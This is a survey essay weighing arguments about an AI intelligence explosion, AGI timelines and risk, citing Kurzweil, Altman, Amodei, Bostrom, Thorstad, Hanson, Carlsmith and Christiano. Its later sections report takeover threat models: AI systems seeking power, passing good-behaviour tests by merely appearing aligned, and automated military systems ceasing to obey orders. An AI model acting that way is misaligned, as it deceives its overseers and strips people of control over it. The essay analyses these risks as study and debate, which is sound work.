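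Kurzweil expects a good outcome mainly because he expects people to merge with the machines. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he predicts that in the 2030s tiny robots will enter the brain through its blood vessels and connect it to computers outside the body, and that this will multiply human intelligence about a millionfold by 2045. If he is right, superintelligence will be an extension of people and will carry their values. He also points to the long decline in poverty, illiteracy and early death as evidence that technology has done more good than harm. He has written at length about technology's dangers, but he argues that giving up broad areas of research would require a totalitarian state and would prolong suffering that the research could relieve.

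Kurzweil expects human-level machines in 2029 and the brain connections some years later, so for a while people would share the world with machines that they had not merged with. If AI research speeds up sharply during that time, superintelligence could arrive before people can merge with it. The merger also might not preserve human values for long, since Kurzweil expects the artificial part of each mind to eventually do nearly all the thinking.

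### Altman's gentle takeoff

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, opened *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025) by saying that takeoff had started and was "much less weird than it seems like it should be". He argued that people quickly get used to each wonder and start asking for the next. They were amazed that AI could write a beautiful paragraph, and soon wondered when it would write a beautiful novel. He therefore expected the singularity to look like a cliff from a distance but feel gradual to the people living through it.

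Altman described existing AI tools as a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", since researchers were already using them to build better AI. If AI lets people do a decade's worth of research in a year or a month, he wrote, progress will be very different. He also described a physical feedback loop, in which people build the first million humanoid robots, which then mine the minerals, drive the trucks and run the factories that produce more robots, chips and data centres. He expected the cost of intelligence to fall towards the cost of electricity as machines take over the building of data centres.

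He predicted that 2026 would probably bring AI systems that could work out new insights, and the fluid-flow result that OpenAI reported in September 2026 fits that prediction. He thought 2027 might bring robots that do useful tasks in the real world. He expects intelligence and energy to become wildly abundant in the 2030s, and he imagines the world solving high-energy physics one year and starting to colonise space the next.

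Altman concedes that whole classes of jobs will disappear, that a small misalignment could do a lot of harm when hundreds of millions of people use the same system, and that one person, company or country might control superintelligence. He suggests solving alignment first and then making superintelligence cheap and widely available. But he also thinks takeoff has already begun, so researchers would have to solve alignment during it, and he doesn't explain how. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, welcomed the essay but objected that Altman was trying to persuade readers that everything would be fine, when by default it clearly would not be.

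Altman argues that society will cope, citing the new work people found after the industrial revolution. But that adjustment took generations, and he predicts changes within a decade.

### Amodei's compressed century

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives a more careful account in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times faster than a person, which he calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He rejects the idea that it would transform the world in days, which is what he means by "the Singularity". He points out that cells take time to grow, experiments often have to follow one another, and many social changes need people's agreement. But he also thinks it would be wrong to expect little from such a system, because researchers find ways around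 many of these limits over time.

Amodei, who used to work in biology, estimates that powerful AI would produce 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He thinks a few broad discoveries, perhaps one a year, account for more than half of all progress in biology. One example is CRISPR. Biologists had known about this bacterial system since the 1980s, but took about 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests to Amodei that skill matters more than luck or long experiments. So he expects that a much larger number of talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast.

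CRISPR gene editing is one example of a discovery that could have been made earlier if somebody had noticed it. We can't infer from one example how many similar discoveries remain, and nobody keeps a list of the promising ideas that failed. Amodei's estimate is an informed guess, as he says himself.

He lists what a century of progress could bring:

- Prevention or treatment of nearly all natural infectious diseases, and a fall of 95 per cent or more in cancer cases and deaths.
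- Prevention of Alzheimer's disease, and cures for most mental illnesses.
- A human lifespan of about 150 years. Life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, though Amodei notes that this came mostly from preventing early deaths and that slowing ageing would take different methods.
- Economic growth of 20 per cent a year in poor countries, which he calls a "dream scenario". Ten years of it would make an economy about six times as large and bring sub-Saharan Africa to roughly China's present income per person.

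Amodei is much less confident about politics. He sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy or peace, and he worries that it will make propaganda and surveillance more effective. He wants democracies to gain a lead in AI and use it as a threat, while offering to share the benefits with countries that join them.

In January 2026 Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long companion essay about the dangers. It discusses AI systems with harmful goals, terrorists and others who use AI to cause destruction, dictators or companies that use it to seize power, mass unemployment, and the side effects of very fast change. AI was already writing much of Anthropic's code, and he thought one generation of AI might be building the next without human help within one or two years. He still called humanity's odds "good" if people act decisively and carefully.

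Part of his optimism comes from what his company has learned by training AI. He says the argument from instrumental convergence assumes an AI with one narrow goal, but Anthropic's researchers have found that models pick up many humanlike motives from the text they learn from, and that later training mostly strengthens some of these and weakens others. Amodei therefore denies that misalignment is inevitable, or that theory alone shows it to be probable. He still thinks AI could be dangerous, because a model could develop a paranoid or violent personality, or draw a terrible conclusion from something it had read about morality.

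In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström (2026) replies that Amodei relies too much on his own experience. Häggström argues that if Amodei has learned from laboratory work why the older predictions will fail, he should explain his reasoning in detail. Häggström has a point, since findings about today's models may not hold for much more capable ones. But the lack of evidence about those models also makes it hard for pessimists to be confident.

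Amodei argues for going ahead partly because of the benefits and partly because he thinks stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, is "fundamentally untenable". The basic recipe is simple, he argues, and authoritarian countries would carry on. He would deny those countries advanced chips for a few years and let democracies use part of the resulting lead to proceed more cautiously. Someone could agree that stopping or substantially slowing AI is not feasible and still wish that the world had more time.

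### What delay costs

Nick Bostrom, whose *Superintelligence* did much to spread the fear of AI, has analyzed the harms of delay in detail. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The patient could die in surgery, but will die without it. Bostrom rejects the comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, because a healthy person gains nothing by playing.

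His first calculation uses the average person alive today, who has about 40 years left. Bostrom supposes that an aligned superintelligence would lower everyone's risk of dying to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year. People would then live for another 1,400 years on average. If launching superintelligence has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, it increases life expectancy whenever

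(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

A launch would raise the average person's life expectancy if the risk were below about 97 per cent. With a 20 per cent risk, for example, the average person could expect 1,120 more years instead of 40. The highest acceptable risk depends on how long people would live after a successful launch and how much better their lives would be.

| Years left after a successful launch | Life as good as now | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
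| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,400 | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

The 97 per cent figure depends almost entirely on the 1,400-year life expectancy. If people lived to 150, as Amodei hopes, a 30-year-old would have about 120 years left, and the same formula would give a limit of about 67 per cent. Even that risk is far higher than most people would accept from a technology. But the calculation only compares launching now with never launching, and developers could also launch later, when it might be safer.

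### How long to wait

In his next model, Bostrom weighs the safety gained by waiting against the people who die in the meantime. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent now and safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Waiting one year lowers the risk by 2 percentage points, but the average person has a 2.5 per cent chance of dying before the launch. That person loses the long life only if the launch would have succeeded, so the expected loss is 80 per cent of 2.5, also 2 points. The gain and the loss almost cancel, and the best delay is only about eight months.

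If the risk starts at 50 per cent, the first year removes 5 points and costs only about 1.25, so it is worth waiting longer. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these delays for different starting risks:

| Risk removed each year | 5% risk now | 20% risk now | 50% risk now | 80% risk now |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
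| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The longest delays come when safety research makes real but fairly slow progress. Faster progress makes a long wait unnecessary, and with almost no progress, waiting mostly means more deaths. The risk can still be very high at the recommended launch date. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, someone who starts at 50 per cent and waits the full 9.4 years would launch at about 19 per cent.

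Some results depend heavily on the assumptions. Suppose the risk is 50 per cent and research removes 1 per cent of it a year. In the basic model, launching immediately is best. If people value each future year 3 per cent less than the year before, the best delay becomes 29 years. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, launching immediately is best again.

Bostrom also considers a pause between building AGI and deploying it widely. He assumes that safety research would go much faster during this pause, because researchers could study the real system and use it in their work. In many versions of the model, the best plan is what he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching AGI quickly and then pausing for a few months or years.

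The pause helps only if developers can safely study the system while they wait. Yudkowsky and Soares would dispute that they can, since an AI capable enough to overpower people might do so before anyone launched it, or might behave well until the pause was over. Bostrom warns that governments might pause too early, push the work into secret military programmes, or turn a short pause into a permanent ban.

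### What the calculation leaves out

Bostrom counts only people alive today and leaves future generations, which extinction would prevent, for later work. Including them could reverse the result. In a 2013 passage that Häggström quotes, Bostrom estimated that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point was worth at least 100 million human lives. About 62 million people die each year, so if each death counts as one ordinary life, even that reduction would justify a delay of more than a year and a half.

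Bostrom also leaves out much of what living people want. In the online discussion of the paper, Jan Kulveit objected that people want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and that a count of healthy years of life misses most of this. Bostrom replied that he had discussed concern for relatives. People may favour delay if they want more time for their grandchildren, or speed if they want to save their parents. He agreed that a wish for humanity to survive needs a separate analysis.

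Another commenter pointed out that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have risked humanity's survival for a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom answered that this is not his all-things-considered view of ethics, but that he wanted to work out what it implies because it could be part of a more plausible view. He added that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people who might live thousands of years from now.

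Kulveit expected people to quote Bostrom's paper as general support for acceleration despite its qualifications. Within days, Clark (2026) summarized the paper in *Import AI 445* under the heading "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it". Bostrom had written that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

Häggström adds that nobody has asked the people who would bear the risk. A patient can refuse surgery, but a company that launches superintelligence decides for everyone. He thinks the company should first get the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

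Delay would also lead to far fewer deaths if medicine could slow ageing without superintelligence. Bostrom gives an example in which doctors expect to cut age-related decline by 90 per cent within five years. Waiting 50 years for safer AI would then lead to about as many deaths as waiting less than ten years does now. This is in tension with Amodei's hopes, because if AI well short of superintelligence can double human lifespans, people have less reason to hurry on to something more powerful.

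### Why an early date becomes good news

Two people can agree that AGI will arrive in 2028 and that it has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, and still disagree about whether arrival in 2028 would be good. Someone who gives great weight to future generations will want more time to reduce the risk, while someone who thinks mainly of people now living may see each year of delay as tens of millions of deaths that AI could have prevented. They disagree about the date because their values differ, so their disagreement isn't evidence about whether an early arrival is more dangerous. Some supporters do claim that starting early makes takeoff slower and safer, but the argument about deaths during a delay doesn't depend on that claim.

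The best launch date also varies from person to person. In the earlier case, a 20 per cent risk falls by 2 points in the first year. A healthy 20-year-old has about a 0.07 per cent chance of dying that year and loses almost nothing by waiting. Someone with a 10 per cent chance of dying loses 8 points, four times the 2 points gained in safety. Bostrom concludes that old, sick and poor people should generally prefer an earlier launch than young, comfortable people should.

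Some people who hold this view run companies that build AI, so their belief in the benefits can affect both when an intelligence explosion happens and how much risk they accept. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) found that a risk of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, and that selfish people who value their own survival should be willing to gamble more. He warned that spreading safety techniques might therefore not always reduce existential risk, presumably because such people might then launch a system they would otherwise have thought too dangerous.

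## The view that no intelligence explosion is coming

Christiano and Amodei disagree about the outcome, but both expect AI to speed up AI research enormously. Sceptics doubt this because they think something will slow the feedback loop, such as harder problems, slow experiments or organisations that take years to change. Few of them say that machines cannot be intelligent, and several expect AI to transform the economy.

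Fisher and Severini argue in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) that the dispute is largely about how technology develops over the long run, a question that knowing how AI works does not settle. Confident claims about acceleration have a long history. Fisher and Severini cite the American historian Henry Adams, who concluded in 1909 from the doubling time of coal extraction that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

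### What Thorstad denies

*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) makes a careful philosophical case against an intelligence explosion. It defines the hypothesis as three claims: that self-improving AI systems will become more generally intelligent, that their intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate for a sustained period, and that this will continue until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people and humanity's fate depends on them.

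Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a meaningful idea and that AI may come close to the human level, but he disputes the growth rates. Intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold at 2 per cent a year, and 20 years if it doubled every two years. Most defenders of the hypothesis therefore assume faster than exponential growth. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, passes a thousand times its starting level at 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18. Thorstad's first reason for doubt is that such claims are extraordinary, so they should start with a low probability and need strong evidence.

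Years of advances arriving in months would not be enough to meet Thorstad's definition. AI research could run ten times as fast for two years and then slow down, which would cause an upheaval without producing anything a thousand times as intelligent as a person. Thorstad concedes that his argument that ideas get harder to find may not rule out research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond what people know now. His reasons therefore count more against the arrival of vastly superhuman machines than against a short burst of very fast progress.

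### Harder ideas, slow steps and physical limits

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. The easy fish go first, and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s it led to less than one. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent. (Stricter rules for approving drugs probably explain part of the first decline.)

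AI researchers would have some advantages, such as being able to master far more of the existing literature than any person. But Thorstad thinks new ideas get harder to find no matter who is looking for them. Supporters of the explosion mostly accept this and include it in their models. They reply that falling productivity alone doesn't rule out an explosion, because better AI also means more and better researchers. The outcome then depends on whether research effort grows faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas, which is what r measures.

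His next reason is bottlenecks. If developers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the remaining tenth, the whole process gets only ten times faster. Building chip factories and generating electricity are obvious candidates for the slow tenth. This is a good argument against a thousandfold speed-up, but even a tenfold one would fit a year of progress into about five weeks.

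Chips also face physical and financial limits. The transistors in the best ones are only about ten times as wide as an atom, packing them closer makes them overheat, and a new factory costs billions of dollars. Kurzweil would answer that a new technology takes over when an old one stalls. A more direct reply is that an explosion could begin with better software on existing chips. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so physics allows intelligence that uses far less power than today's data centres. Thorstad is surely right that intelligence has a limit, but nobody knows how far above human intelligence it is.

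### Does more computing buy much more intelligence?

Thorstad's last reason is that intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than the resources used to produce it. Between 1972 and 2022, the number of transistors in the best chips rose from 3,500 to 114 billion, a 33-million-fold increase. He doubts that anyone would say computers became 33 million times as intelligent. He also cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

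These results depend heavily on the scale used. Chess players use Elo ratings, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one. If a program gains 400 points every few years, its rating grows linearly, but its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially. Thorstad challenges defenders of the hypothesis to supply a better measure of intelligence that grows exponentially. The challenge is fair, but his own measure doesn't show that intelligence really grows linearly.

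Steady gains can also carry a system past an important threshold. A chess program that improves at a constant rate will one day beat the world champion, and after that no human can beat it. AI's mathematical results in 2026 show that slow returns on computing power can still take AI beyond what the best people have managed, but not that the returns are increasing. This part of Thorstad's case therefore describes the trend better than it supports practical conclusions.

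### Chalmers, Bostrom and the history of chips

Chalmers supported his proportionality thesis with the example of Turing, who designed the computer. Thorstad replies that this one success came early in computing, before the easy discoveries ran out, so it cannot show that the thesis would hold through many rounds of self-improvement. He adds that plenty of people were probably more intelligent than Turing and much worse at designing computers, so intelligence and the ability to design intelligent systems may not rise together.

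Bostrom's argument has an equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how much effort each unit of improvement takes. Suppose that effort rises in proportion to the system's intelligence, I. Leaving out constants, the result depends on what happens to recalcitrance:

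| Recalcitrance | Equation | Growth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Falls as 1/I | dI/dt = I² | Reaches infinity on a definite date |
| Stays constant | dI/dt = I | Exponential |
| Rises as I | dI/dt = 1 | Linear |

Bostrom used the 1/I case for his fast model. He justified it by supposing that systems had been doubling in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort, which he thought was about right for Moore's law plus better software. Thorstad objects that effort was far from constant, since doubling a chip's capacity took eighteen times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. He also objects that doubling the hardware does not double the intelligence.

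The eighteen-fold rise weakens the case for an intelligence explosion less than it seems to, because it measures the effort behind each doubling, and each doubling adds twice as many transistors as the one before. At one doubling every two years, capacity grew by a factor of about three million over the period, so the effort behind each *added transistor* fell by a factor of more than 100,000. Measured in transistors, recalcitrance in Bostrom's sense fell steeply. Thorstad's other objection is much more serious, because without a way to convert transistors into intelligence, we cannot use the history of chips to determine which row of the table applies.

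Bostrom also gives five reasons to expect recalcitrance to stay low. Thorstad finds three plausible but thinks they fall well short of an explosion. For example, an AI would improve by reading the whole Library of Congress, but humanity already has that knowledge, and it "has only taken us so far". The other two reasons are that a single clever software insight might produce superintelligence, and that AI might become good enough at general reasoning to improve itself rapidly. Thorstad accepts that both are possible but says Bostrom offers no evidence for either and mostly restates the hypothesis.

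Thorstad infers that without an intelligence explosion, the usual argument for existential catastrophe loses much of its force, because one AI is less likely to get far enough ahead to dominate the world and its abilities will be less overwhelming. He points out that even someone who used every nuclear weapon in an attempt to kill everyone would probably fail, so showing that AI could hack banks or manipulate voters doesn't show that it could cause an existential catastrophe. A more distant danger would also be less urgent, since later generations would understand the technology better and have more money to deal with it. In *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, an episode of the podcast Into AI Safety, he recommends work on poverty, disease and the rise of authoritarianism instead.

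The point about urgency has weakened the most over time. It requires powerful AI to be both far off and slow to improve itself, but AI companies now use AI agents for much of their own research. The points about domination and destructive power do not depend in the same way on when powerful AI arrives.

### From the complexity brake to lossy self-improvement

In 2011 Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves answered Kurzweil with an idea they called the complexity brake. They argued that the more deeply scientists understand a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. In a passage reprinted in *The Complexity Brake*, a post on Arnold Kling's blog, they applied this to the brain, where evolution has shaped every structure for a particular job.

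AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* sets out Allen's argument that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. In his view, writing the software requires a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, a way of duplicating brains, or a way of building something equivalent from scratch, and he expected none of these by 2045. If he was right, people would have longer to prepare, but his argument doesn't bear on how dangerous human-level AI would be once it arrived.

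Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil Responds*, complained that Allen seemed not to have read the book he was criticising. Cannon (2011) gave a better answer in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, arguing that engineers can copy and simulate things they do not understand. Cannon was thinking of brain scans, but machine learning has proved the point. That version of the complexity brake has failed, because developers have trained very capable systems without a theory of the brain and without much understanding of the systems themselves.

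The AI researcher Nathan Lambert has revived the idea without relying on neuroscience. In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), on his blog Interconnects, he agrees that AI is becoming central to AI research. But he expects friction to waste more and more of the effort as companies add agents and computing power, so progress will look more linear than exponential.

Some of the friction comes from the research itself. AI agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error in predicting text, but lowering that error does not always make the model more useful. Lambert says that more than 90 per cent of the challenge in the later stages of training is getting the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance without making the model worse at something else. The best researchers can weigh many such measures at once. He says that automated machine learning, which caused excitement during his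 doctorate between 2017 and 2022, never changed his job.

More friction comes from the difficulty of directing many agents at once. A researcher gains a lot from directing three or four agents, but few people can find good work for thirty or forty, and hardly anyone could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Lambert expects AI managers to have the same problem, because copies of similar models tend to produce similar ideas. He thinks it would be nearly impossible to direct 10,000 of them at one problem.

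Company leaders also decide who gets the computers. Lambert doubts that they will let AI systems run billions of dollars' worth of experiments from start to finish, which he sees as a reason to worry less about a fast takeoff and loss of control. He still expects "momentous, socially destabilizing changes" within a few years, and perhaps AI that could replace most remote workers. His reassurance about control is the weakest part of his argument, because leaders under pressure from a rival could hand those decisions to AI systems, as they do in *AI 2027*.

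### Scepticism after the mathematics of 2026

Klainerman reports that OpenAI's solution to the fluid-flow problem took as many as 10,000 agents working together and many millions of dollars' worth of computing. This is strong evidence against Lambert's claim about directing 10,000 agents at one problem, but weaker evidence about AI research, because a proof is either correct or not, while a new AI model can be better in some ways and worse in others.

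AI can do first-rate research mathematics, and in October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds more AI-generated manuscripts in the field. AI systems can also improve their own coding tools and some of the algorithms that developers use to train them. Klainerman, writing in the same month, thinks this is still a long way from self-sustaining improvement. He compares it with attempts to create life in the laboratory, where chemists have made many of the components and the hard part is getting them to sustain one another.

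He also doubts that AI will invent new frameworks, because training needs a measure of error to reduce, called a loss function. "What is the loss function for discovering algebra", he asks, or for calculus or evolution? But natural selection had no such measure either, yet it produced brains that discovered calculus. An explosion might also not need new frameworks if thousands of smaller improvements were enough. Klainerman thinks it is irresponsible to predict that AGI will soon kill everyone. He worries about nearer harms, including the loss of proper credit for ideas and the demoralisation of young mathematicians.

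Some direct evidence supports the gap between checkable and open-ended work. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes early tests in which AI agents tried to do open-ended AI research and write papers about it. Expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. The tests need repeating as models improve, and the three researchers plan to do so.

Reports from AI companies are consistent with Lambert's picture so far. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company is handing a growing share of AI development to AI and that this is speeding up its work. It adds that full recursive self-improvement has not arrived and is not inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions are ready for. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) predicts that the effective workforce of each leading company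 will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two. Lambert could accept that prediction, because he disputes how much each extra worker adds.

Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates claims about where AI is heading from claims about how fast and how far it will go. The year's results are strong evidence against sceptics who denied the direction, but much weaker evidence against arguments about speed and scale, such as those based on diminishing returns, slow experiments and open-ended research.

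### Many small innovations

The economist Robin Hanson thinks growth could become far faster than it is now, but doubts that a single AI system would quickly outpace everyone else. He debated this with Yudkowsky in late 2008, in blog posts later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is slang for an AI improving itself very quickly.

Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that asks investors for money to develop a set of tools, use them to make better tools, and keep the results to itself until it can dominate most industries. He thought the closest real case was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team had a lead of many years in the most important technology of the century. But by the early 1970s Engelbart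 had lost most of his funding, and the team broke up.

Hanson doubted that even seeing modern software in advance would have made much difference. Good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually build up across a large community of makers and users. He thought AI would be the same. He also argued that information leaks between competitors, which is partly why farming and industry did not leave one winner in control of everything.

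Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools had left their users' brains unchanged. Humans have invented writing and science, but they still think with the same kind of brain as the first farmers. An AI that could rewrite its own code would improve its ability to make further improvements. He added that human thinking is full of visible flaws, so much better minds must be possible. Hanson answered that anyone can see that a car's bumper is too heavy without knowing how to build a car. Noticing flaws doesn't tell us how quickly an AI could find ways to fix them.

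Both have been partly right. Lambert describes building leading models as making many ideas fit together, which is much closer to Hanson's view. But he also says two or perhaps three companies are pulling ahead as an oligopoly, which is less like innovation spread across an economy. Hanson had also expected the first human-level AI to be a copy of a human brain, but Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* notes that machine learning has advanced much faster than brain copying.

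In *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), Hanson objected that the foom scenario needs too many things to happen together. An AI must find a far faster way to improve itself, the method must work for a wide range of tasks and keep working over many orders of magnitude, and the AI must become an agent with plans of its own. Yet in a passage quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he expects that some time in the next few centuries the world economy will probably go through a transition of about a decade, after which it may double every few months.

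Hanson infers from this that people will have time to respond. When he and Yudkowsky discussed an AI that took two years to surge, Hanson said that if it became visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky said that keeping a project secret for two years was difficult but hardly unheard of. A commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* put Hanson's probability of AI doom below 1 per cent and Yudkowsky's above 99 per cent, though according to the same discussion, many people would count Hanson's good outcome as doom. In that outcome, as Yudkowsky described it, AIs with all sorts of motives do most of the economy's work, and existing laws protect humans because the AIs need those laws too. Yudkowsky thought the AIs would simply agree among themselves to leave humans out.

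Gradual progress is not necessarily low-risk. Astral Codex Ten names Christiano as Hanson's successor on the gradual side of the debate, and Christiano is now among those most worried about an AI takeover.

### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor look beyond AI companies to the people who have to use their products. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI with electricity and the internet. Both technologies changed the world, but Narayanan and Kapoor call them "normal" because neither was a separate species with a will of its own. After some confusion about the word, they explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

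Their November 2026 essay with Rishi Bommasani moves further towards the opposing view. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly, call it transformative and take seriously the possibility that it could automate AI research. But they maintain that how fast society changes will depend more on people and organisations than on what AI can do.

Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. Even if AI designs promising drugs very quickly, patients still have to wait years for clinical trials. Unlike many sceptics, they also ask whether computer simulations could replace some of the testing and whether regulators could work differently. They criticise people who treat existing institutions as fixed, and cite the resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. Their forecast therefore depends partly on whether people choose to change institutions. If Kapoor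 and colleagues succeed in speeding institutions up, AI's benefits will arrive sooner, and so may some of the disruption.

Critics reply that AI could speed up its own adoption. AEI's *The Coming Acceleration* accepts that steam engines, electricity and the internet took decades to spread, but argues that AI which improves itself could cut this to years. The progress of 2026 has not settled whether AI will spread that fast, because solving a mathematical problem is little evidence of how fast a hospital or a court will change.

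The argument from slow adoption also does not rule out an intelligence explosion inside an AI company, which can use its own software without anyone else's permission. It suggests that the wider upheaval would come later. The argument applies better to benefits than to harms, because a hospital can test a new system for years before using it but cannot delay a cyberattack until the hospital is ready.

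Kapoor and colleagues plan for harms of that kind. They expect very capable models to remain widely available, so they do not think society can rely on aligning each model or keeping it away from dangerous people. They want alignment to be one of many defences, and they call resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from damage, the most neglected defence. A resilient hospital would keep treating patients after an attack shut down its computers, whether the attacker was a criminal using AI or an AI that nobody controlled.

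## The view that AGI is dangerous with or without an explosion

Some people who worry about AI think AGI would be dangerous even if it arrived after decades of steady progress, with people doing all the research. Someone who holds this view can accept everything Thorstad says about growth rates and still reject his conclusion about the danger.

### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, set out the argument as a chain of probabilities. Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true. Carlsmith considers AI systems with three properties: they outdo the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion; they make and carry out plans; and they understand what they could do if they had power over people.

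| Premise, for the period up to 2070 | Probability | Running product |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would seek power in unintended ways are much easier to build than ones that would not, and still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of these systems do seek power, and cause over $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 14% |
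| The problem grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith therefore put the risk at about 5 per cent, and by May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10 per cent. The first two premises look much more likely to be true now than they did in 2021, since companies already sell agents that make plans and AI has outperformed experts at some of these tasks. Setting the probability of both to 100 per cent and keeping his original figures for the others gives a risk of about 10 per cent.

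None of the premises includes a fast takeoff. Carlsmith says people use "takeoff" for several things: rapid progress, a break with past trends, one group getting far ahead, an AI-driven feedback loop, or a single system improving itself. He thinks each could matter but assumes none of them. The second premise depends on how useful the systems are, and the third on how well developers can control what training produces. Speed matters most for the fourth and fifth, because people have to notice a misbehaving system and stop it. But they could also fail because the system deceives them, or because they depend on it too much to stop using it.

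Carlsmith illustrates the last possibility by imagining that scientists engineer chimpanzees cleverer than people, keep them in a laboratory and reward them with food for solving problems. If the chimpanzees could design a vaccine during a pandemic, or help a candidate win an election, somebody would use them despite the risk, and rivals would feel they had to follow. The chimpanzees would gain influence without becoming any cleverer. People could lose control of their future without a single chimpanzee ruling the world, just as today's chimpanzees have lost control of theirs although no single human rules over them.

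Carlsmith's final probability is much less reliable than the chain of premises behind it. Giving the third premise a 4 per cent chance of being true, instead of 40, cuts his answer to a tenth. He warns that the estimate may be too low, because people hesitate to call any premise nearly certain, so splitting an argument into more steps tends to lower the result, and because a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true. He admits that it may also be too high, because his scenario feels like one very specific way for the future to go and most of the people he discusses it with already share his concern. The chain is most useful for finding which premise two people disagree about.

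### Getting what people measure

Two years before Carlsmith's report, Paul Christiano described a less dramatic route to the same end. His essay *What failure looks like* (2019) starts from the fact that trial and error works best on goals people can measure quickly. A police force can use AI to reduce the number of reported crimes, but the AI might do this by preventing crime or by discouraging people from reporting it, and both would lower the number. A company could likewise raise its profits by improving its products or by manipulating its customers.

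At first, people would notice such problems and choose better measures. But as AI systems took over more of the work, Christiano argued, the economy would become too complicated for anyone to correct like this. People would need more AI to manage it, and they would have trained that AI on something measurable too. People would honestly disagree about whether anything was wrong, since many would be getting richer. Humans would slowly lose the ability to steer society, which Christiano called "going out with a whimper".

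He also described a way of "going out with a bang". Training might produce some systems that seek influence, either for its own sake or as a means to something else. These systems would do well in training because being helpful is a good way to gain influence, and tests for good behaviour would favour the ones that were best at appearing to behave well. They would remain useful until a crisis such as a war or cyberattack left people unable to recover if many automated systems failed together. Automated military systems might then stop obeying orders.

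Christiano thought fast progress would make all this worse, but he was "scared even if we have several years". With a fast enough takeoff, he expected the same problems to occur inside one AI laboratory. In the essay, he argued that the danger comes from how people train AI and what they use it for, and he did not predict that progress would be slow. He wrote that he did not know how often training produces influence-seeking systems, which is the essay's largest gap.

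### Losing influence without a rebellion

In Carlsmith's argument and in Christiano's "bang", some AI systems pursue the wrong goals. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that humanity could lose control even if every AI system did what its owner asked. They think economies and governments serve people fairly well largely because they need people to work, pay taxes and obey the law. If AI did these things better and more cheaply, much of the pressure to serve people would disappear.

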